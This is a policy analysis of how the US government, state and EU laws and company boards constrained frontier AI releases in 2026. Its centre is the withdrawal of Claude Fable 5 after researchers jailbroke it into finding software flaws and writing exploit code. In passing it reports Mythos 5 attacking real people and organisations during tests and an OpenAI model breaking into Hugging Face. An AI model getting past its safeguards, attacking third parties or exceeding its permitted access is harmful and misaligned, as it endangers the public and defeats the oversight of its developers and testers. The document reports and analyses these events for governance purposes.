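On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. The company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios reports that on the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called senior officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning.

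Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to do so. A formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening.

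| Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected partners | Unreleased, but shown to the government |
| 12 June | Disabled for all customers | Disabled for all customers | Unreleased |
| 26 June | Disabled | Roughly 100 US companies and agencies | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Public, with stricter filters | US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Limited preview |
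| 9 July | Public | As before | Public |

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Officials said in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the jailbreak opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had found several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. It said that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

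If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported jailbreak added almost no risk, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government's response was out of proportion. But a mild example does not prove that the jailbreak would fail on more dangerous requests. Officials who had just learned of it had reason to worry that it might work on those too, though they published no evidence that it did.

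They also disagree about how Anthropic responded. David Sacks, a presidential technology adviser, said chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to the company told Fox Business that officials gave no details in their first call and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says the letter did not explain the security concern. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without a record of the calls.

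Export law was poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, every American customer could have kept using a model that officials considered unsafe. Tom's Hardware also mentions a report that a Chinese group had accessed the model, which would better explain the use of export law. But Anthropic was already blocking users in hostile countries, and the directive also cut off allies.

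An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions the legal basis. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, but the essay casts doubt on whether this applies to someone who could merely ask a model for an answer it has not yet written. The government could instead have added the model to its list of controlled items, but in 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

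### What the withdrawal achieved

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says that CAISI tested the safeguards before and after this change and found them "extraordinarily strong" both times. The improvement was narrow, and the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the model less useful to some of the people who repair software.

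For about two weeks, the directive also took Mythos 5 away from the organisations that were using it to find flaws. Anthropic could still use both models internally, but its foreign staff could not. The withdrawal may have prevented some misuse of Fable 5, but no public evidence shows that anyone had used the jailbreak to cause harm.

The more lasting change was to Anthropic's relationship with the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June and set out his terms in a letter seen by Reuters. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

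Anthropic separately promised to give officials earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign staff and computing power to government testing. These promises could reduce risk more than the withdrawal did, because testers could find a jailbreak before millions of people can use the model.

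The dispute also showed that developers and officials had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score four things: how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, so it was easy to use. It would still score low on the first criterion if other models could do the same work. A jailbreak that needed weeks of skilled effort but helped experts attack power grids might deserve a faster response.

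### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when it announced the series on 26 June. Sol is the most capable of the three models in the series. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said it accepted this restriction as the quickest way to a broader release, but did not want such restrictions to become normal because they keep the best tools from users, companies and defenders.

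OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the participation of its GPT-5.6 preview partners with the government. Other accounts give officials a larger role. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies in the preview. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted names for approval. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cited a report in The Information that the administration would decide on access case by case, after two White House offices had raised concerns. The criteria were unclear. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that OpenAI did not disclose the companies' names or what kinds of organisations they were.

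The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In the meantime, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's outside testers were also still looking for weaknesses, and the company had planned two more weeks of human testing before launch, so some of the delay might have happened without the government's request.

The preview gave testers and selected defenders extra time, though 13 days is too short to repair much software. It was also less disruptive than the withdrawal of Fable 5, because customers did not yet depend on the model. OpenAI assessed Sol as below its Critical threshold for hacking. In tests with the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself.

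### Requests and approvals

Officials deny that they approve releases. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received approval, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said that companies alone decided when and how widely to release a model, and that any testing was voluntary.

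Other statements by officials are hard to reconcile with this. On 30 June, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In a letter on 26 June, reported by Fortune (2026), he had allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". An administration official also told Axios in June that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences first.

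The official's denial may be correct about the order, which requires no permission. However, Anthropic did need permission while the export controls applied. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. In the June Axios report, a person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer defy the White House.

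That also seems the best description of the GPT-5.6 preview. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day the preview began. Its author had predicted, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would become compulsory in practice. Cooperation remained voluntary in other cases. In July, for example, Google gave officials early access to its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model without any known threat from the government.

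### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework required by the order was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia met officials in Washington to go through it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the government had no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

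The question of coverage matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release. The order's definition depends on hacking ability and doesn't distinguish between hosted models and published weights. Covering open-weight models would help only if their developers took part, and Chinese companies have little reason to give the NSA a model before publishing it. A US review can therefore delay access to dangerous abilities only until a developer outside the review publishes an equally capable model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

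Sharing with foreign governments matters because the UK's AISI is one of the few public bodies that can test frontier models thoroughly. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The June directive then prohibited access by foreign nationals, including AISI's British staff. They had access to Mythos 5 again by late July, when the model attacked real people and organisations during their tests.

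If the framework denies AISI access to new models until after release, developers and the public lose an independent check. US agencies might have found the same behaviour, but they test for different things, and the order directs them to focus on hacking. Britain would also have less time to prepare for new forms of attack. Some European lawmakers already saw the June directive as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI that their countries depended on.

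In October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to work on AI and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations. Those consultations could bring in people who had no part in the August framework. But with the intelligence director in charge, decisions about access may become more secret.

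### The case for review

The government has secret information about foreign hackers and about weaknesses in its own systems, so it may see a danger that a developer's tests would miss. If it learns about a model early, it can also repair those systems before attackers get access to the model. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to sensors, lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, which governments have long controlled.

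Government review also means that the company profiting from a release is no longer the only judge of its safety. Anthropic objected to the June directive but still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Little public evidence shows how much government review has helped. Amazon, not a government tester, found the jailbreak that led to the directive. Review also did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests. CAISI's private evaluations may have led developers to fix serious problems, but outsiders wouldn't know.

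### Objections to how the government does it

Secrecy drew the broadest criticism. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Officials have a good reason to hide the benchmark's questions, since developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. But the government could publish its procedure, including who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it, without revealing the questions.

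Officials' broad discretion makes the secrecy worse. Anthropic had to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of a letter that gave no details, and the Commerce Department kept the power to do it again. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases, because no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. A company that does not know the standard may become more careful, but it may also put its effort into staying on good terms with officials, which does much less for safety.

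Discretion also makes favouritism possible. Before Trump signed the order, the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any administration would eventually use such a choke point as a political tool. In June, the government forced Anthropic, with which it had long been in dispute, to withdraw Fable 5 but asked OpenAI to limit a launch. Favouritism might not explain the difference, since Fable 5 was already public and OpenAI was willing to wait. But without published criteria, neither company can show whether it was treated fairly.

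The selection of customers raises the same problem. A company with early access to GPT-5.6 could repair its software or improve its products before its competitors, and those competitors could not find out why officials had approved that company. A thirteen-day lead is small, but the advantage would add up if the same companies got early access to every new model.

Large developers may benefit too, because they can afford to keep experts in Washington and lend computing power to government testers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress soon after the August meeting, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". If that description is right, the burden would fall hardest on a small developer whose model crossed the threshold. But the threshold is based on a model's ability, and most small developers are far from reaching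 it, so they avoid review. The advantage of large customers over small ones is therefore a greater concern than that of large developers over small ones, at least while only a few companies can build covered models.

The Congressional Research Service warns that review creates its own security risk, because government systems will hold sensitive details about many models and become a target for hackers. It adds that the framework could fail to catch dangers if developers decline to take part, the definition of covered models is too narrow, or 30 days is too short.

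### The request to pause cryptography research

According to reports in December, the government had tried to influence developers' research as well as their releases. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research into cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking and private messages. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the companies were to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither company had confirmed or denied the request at that point.

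VandeHei (2026) adds in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken commonly used encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some officials feared that China would steal the work. It is unclear whether every company paused. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

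Withholding a model would not prevent theft, but pausing the research would, because there would be no result to steal. The extra time from a pause could be valuable because replacing encryption across the internet takes much longer than patching a browser. Messages that attackers have already copied also stay at risk, because their owners cannot re-encrypt those copies.

But a pause at two or three American companies does not stop researchers elsewhere. It could leave defenders less prepared if a foreign group found the same weaknesses and kept them secret. The pause helps most if the small team keeps looking for weaknesses and organisations use the time to switch to the newer standards. In early December, the NSA publicly warned organisations to switch faster. That warning probably reduced risk more reliably than the reported pause, because switching helps no matter who makes the next discovery.

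VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but he does not name them. He describes the NSA's role as resembling "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of it as proactive. If he is right, the White House's July statement that companies alone decide on releases is now inaccurate and may always have been.

On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). That statement could be true even if the agency did ask for a pause, because cryptography is a small part of AI research.

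## Which laws and company structures bind developers beyond a single release?

The US government's interventions in June 2026 concerned particular models, while laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois set standing duties for every model above a certain size. These laws mostly require developers to plan for catastrophic risks, follow their plans and report what goes wrong. California's law gives no official the power to block a release. Anthropic and OpenAI also have bodies outside ordinary management with some power over releases, but management seems to have made the best-known decisions to hold back a model in 2026.

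### Four laws

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations. It places most duties on "large" developers, whose revenue was above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definitions. New York's RAISE Act first defined large developers by computing power but now uses revenue too, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

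The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that arise from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely. According to the law firm Steptoe, the EU presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer calculations as having systemic risk.

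| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Before release | Risk assessment during development (code of practice) | Published safety framework; confidential summaries of internal risks | Safety plan; disclosure statement before development or use | As in California, plus a disclosure statement |
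| At release | Risk report to the EU's AI Office (code of practice) | Public transparency report | Transparency report | Public transparency report |
| After a serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm (code of practice) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who checks | AI Office | Attorney general and emergency-services office | New office in the financial regulator, and attorney general | Independent auditors, attorney general and emergency agency |
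| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The act lets the new office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so officials could add detail without a new law. The figure for New York's fines comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

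Many details of the EU's rules come from a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. They still have to obey the act if they offer such models in the EU, but they must show the Commission that they comply in another adequate way.

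### What triggers a duty

In California, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it lets a third party use a new frontier model. This rule covers limited releases, unless their main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card is enough if it contains this information.

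California's law imposes weaker duties for internal use of a model than for public release. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. If a company starts using a model for AI research in January and releases it in June, officials might receive a summary in spring, but the law would not require the company to tell the public about the model until June.

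The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* covers risks from development as well as use, but its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a company can place a model on the market by building it into its own system and putting that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk. The act may therefore cover a model that helps run a company's operations but not one that only does AI research.

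The code covers more of a company's internal work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable, with a safety margin. They define "acceptable" themselves but must justify the definition. They must also report to the AI Office how they use the model to build or oversee other models, and how they plan to develop it over the next six months. This could alert officials that AI is speeding up research, but usually late, because the report is due only when the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a signatory that has sent an interim report send the full one up to 15 business days afterwards, so the office does not approve models in advance.

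A threshold based on computing power misses models that become dangerous with less of it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. If he counted calculations the way California's law does, the law did not require transparency reports for those models, though Anthropic publishes system cards. The threshold will also cover a growing number of models that are no longer at the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Starting in January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

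The definition of an incident leaves a larger gap. In California and Illinois, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury, or catastrophic harm. By then, it is too late for the state to prepare. Signatories to the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The state definitions also might not cover the Hugging Face break-in by an OpenAI model. If nobody was hurt, it would probably count only if the model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

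Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. This definition would not cover a company gradually gaining power through its internal models.

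The definition avoids one problem with marginal risk. It excludes dangerous information only if people can already get it from a source other than this kind of AI model, so a developer cannot use the exclusion to excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same answers.

### Enforcement

A large developer in California can be fined for breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement about its compliance. But it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and such a rule would not have stopped it. The rule does make quiet changes harder, and a company has to follow a commitment for as long as it stays in the framework.

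Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year and show it unredacted documents. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions where necessary. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and followed its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with weak standards could pass.

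Fines can be much larger in the EU than in California. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly matter to such a company, although a lawsuit by the attorney general could damage its reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also lists access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement powers.

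Using those powers well takes expertise. When the Commission published the code in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was assigned to track frontier developments. A company might correctly expect to avoid a large fine if the regulator lacks the staff to find a violation.

### Evidence of changed behaviour

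New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how developers behave under them. California's law has been in force for almost a year, but its effect is hard to separate from what companies were already doing. The legislature noted that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks, though some reported too little. One visible result of the law is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, but it is weak evidence of safer models because OpenAI might have taken the same precautions without it.

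California's first public summary of incidents is due in January 2027. It will combine and anonymise the reports, so readers may learn how often incidents occur but not which company was responsible. If a developer delayed a launch because it had not finished a legally required assessment, that would be better evidence that the law constrains releases. OpenAI cited its own standards when it explained its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so that case is not evidence of a law's effect.

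The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. The companies may have found the bill easy to accept because they already did much of what it required. It could still change the behaviour of less careful competitors, which would put cautious developers at less of a disadvantage.

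### Boards, trusts and safety committees

A company's board can stop a project even if no law covers the model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to make the board less dependent on investors. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of the directors, eventually a majority. The trust can refuse to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. Beyond that, it would have to act through the directors it chooses, which is a slow way to stop a launch. In the 2023 design, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

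OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has more direct powers. Since the company's restructuring in October 2025, the foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the restructuring, said the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the company's risk thresholds allowed it. However, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so the two boards were less independent than the structure suggests.

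OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board showed how hard such powers can be to use. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but most employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to stop the launch.

Committees inside a company, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, are better informed but depend more on its executives. The EU code is meant to strengthen internal oversight. Its preferred arrangement includes a board committee that oversees the risks and a senior executive who monitors them without also running research or products, though the code does not give that executive a veto.

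Companies can hold back a valuable model, as the decisions on GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview show. But an independent body matters most when management wants a release, and these decisions are not evidence that the trust or the foundation would stop one.

### Whistleblower protection

Employees may be the only people who know that an internal model is dangerous or that a public report is false. California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. These employees can report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, to state or federal authorities or to someone with authority inside the company. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to silence them. In California, if an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that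 it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

Large developers in both states must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who reported every month and inform directors every quarter. California's law already contains these duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as an improvement on that law.

An engineer who discovers a danger but has no responsibility for safety must rely on general whistleblower law. Illinois amended its general law to protect people who in good faith report violations of the new act. Neither state's special protection covers an employee who goes to a journalist. New York's final law has no whistleblower protection because negotiators removed it, along with independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

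The EU code lists a ban on retaliation as one sign of a healthy company culture. The experts who led the drafting thought existing legal protection had gaps, and asked the AI Office to create a channel for anonymous reports about AI. Such a channel would help most with internal models, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about them.

### Liability and licensing

Unlike a fine for breaking a rule, liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. That would give developers a reason to address dangers that regulators haven't anticipated. But victims would have to prove that a particular model caused the harm, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns. In Qi's model, firms still had an advantage in releasing first even when they were charged an amount equal to the harm.

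The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have shielded some developers from liability for critical harms unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or agree to follow the EU's safety requirements. The shield would have encouraged companies to publish their plans, but it would also have protected a company that published a plan and then caused a disaster through ordinary carelessness.

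Licensing could require developers to get permission to train or release a model. New York and Illinois have a registration requirement that closely resembles this in form. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model there, and the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. In Illinois, a company that fails to file risks a fine of $1,000 a day.

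A draft federal bill, the "Great American AI Act", would license auditors instead of developers. The government would approve and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would then hire (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. Licensing would address a weakness of the Illinois audits, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one. Licensing alone would not give the auditor the power to stop a release.

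### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain wants to negotiate it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims for this "Manchester Compact". People should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check their work. AI should also serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

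An agreement that included China could cover developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai, whose open-weight models limit what American rules alone can achieve. But the announcement contains no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, so the compact doesn't require developers to do anything until governments agree on details. The AISI was due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting.

Britain plans to seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). For now, Burnham is asking companies to be open and offering them AISI's help with testing. AISI therefore depends on the companies' cooperation and, as the export directive in June showed, on the US government's.

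## Do release decisions matter more than institutions?

Over a long series of frontier models, institutions probably matter more than any single release decision. Institutions here include laws, oversight bodies, company governance and society's own preparation, such as faster software repairs and stockpiles of protective equipment. Withholding one model does nothing about the company's next model, its rivals' models or its internal use of the withheld model. But one release can outweigh years of institution-building if the model is far more dangerous than others, nobody else would soon release a comparable one, and the release can't be reversed.

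### The two compared

| | One release decision | Laws and oversight bodies | Preparation by society |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a rival soon releases an equal model | Loses most of its effect | Still work if they cover the rival | Still works |
| Can people correct a mistake? | Yes, unless the developer published the weights | Yes, but slowly | Usually, at the cost of wasted money |
| Reach over internal use | None, unless the developer also stops using the model | Some, mostly through reports | None, though it can limit the damage |
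| Reach over other developers | Only by example | Those within the jurisdiction | Protects against models from all of them |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | Months to years | Months to years |
| Durability | Usually months | Until officials repeal the rules or stop enforcing them | As long as someone maintains it |
| Scope for abuse | A developer can favour some users | Officials can favour some companies | Small |

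The clearest advantage of a release decision is speed. Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 within hours of receiving the government's letter in June 2026. Institutions take longer to build. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March, and it doesn't take effect until January 2027. But institutions can be used quickly once they exist, and the government could act so fast in June only because export law was already in place.

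Laws reach further than a single release decision, but existing ones address internal use mainly by requiring reports, and they do little about foreign developers that publish weights for anyone to download. Preparation helps even against those models, because a repaired browser resists an attack whichever company built the attacker's model. Company governance outlasts a single decision and covers internal use, but only at one company, whose executives can often rewrite the rules.

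### A worked example

Suppose companies make ten releases, each with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent. The total risk is also about 9.6 per cent if one release carries a risk of 8 per cent and the other nine carry 0.2 per cent each. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the releases as independent.

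| | Ten releases at 1% each | One at 8%, nine at 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Someone blocks the most dangerous release | 8.6% | 1.8% |
| Institutions halve the risk of every release | 4.9% | 4.9% |

If ten releases carry equal risk, blocking one removes only a tenth of the total, while halving the risk of every release removes half. But if one release carries most of the risk, blocking it reduces the total more than halving the risk of all ten.

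Blocking works this well only if someone can tell which release is dangerous. If they block one of the nine safer models by mistake, the total risk stays at 9.5 per cent. They would need to pick correctly about 60 per cent of the time to reduce risk as much, on average, as institutions that halve every risk. A random choice would be right 10 per cent of the time.

The total risk also depends on whether a rival follows. If another developer soon publishes a model with the same 8 per cent risk, the total returns to 9.6 per cent. If defenders use the delay to halve that model's risk, the total is 5.7 per cent. The preparation causes the improvement, but defenders might not have had time for it if the first developer hadn't waited.

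Institutions have a similar weakness. If the 8 per cent release comes from a developer outside the law's reach, halving the other nine risks still leaves a total risk of 8.8 per cent. Assuming that institutions can halve the risk is also generous, since no evidence yet shows that any AI law has done so. The best result comes from blocking the dangerous release and halving the other risks, which leaves 0.9 per cent.

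Nobody knows which column is closer to reality. Open-weight models have mostly become better at hacking in a series of steps, which suggests this risk is spread over many releases. But the first model that can design a new pandemic pathogen might carry a large share of the risk by itself. Its developer might not recognise it in time, because it has become hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

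### Capabilities that arrive anyway

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks that keeping dangerous capabilities away from bad actors indefinitely is the wrong goal. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. Few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, so governments can keep track of those companies. But a government that wants to stop novices from hacking the power grid has to restrict a specific capability, and the cost of reproducing any given capability falls quickly.

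She compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few large enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a term Delaney and Acharya also use. People then know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many pathogens and stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these measures as a sketch, since she is not an expert in these fields.

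Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Suppose testers see an ability coming six months before any model has it, and open-weight models gain it seven months after the first model does. Defenders then have 13 months to prepare instead of seven. A good forecast can therefore give defenders as much extra time as a long delay, without keeping the model from anyone.

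*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes where this kind of preparation can help. It divides the path from an AI capability to its harmful effects into five steps. One of its examples is a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails.

| Step | Example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes convincing emails | Train the model without that ability |
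| Diffusion | The company releases the model | Withhold it or release it in stages |
| Use | The criminal writes to the staff of an arms manufacturer | Make names and addresses harder to find |
| Initial harm | An employee believes the email, and the criminal gets in | Train staff and limit who can open sensitive files |
| Impact | The criminal sells weapon designs to a foreign state | Plant false documents among the real ones |

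Release decisions affect only the second step. Bernardi and colleagues expect controls on the first two steps to weaken as the number of developers grows. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power by 2024. Such controls also block good uses. A model that refuses questions about viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and people working on treatments.

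They compare controls on AI with cutting carbon emissions, and adaptation to AI with building flood defences. They cite an OECD estimate that about 27 per cent of climate finance goes to adaptation. They think policy on advanced AI has focused too much on controls, and want more attention to adaptation as a complement.

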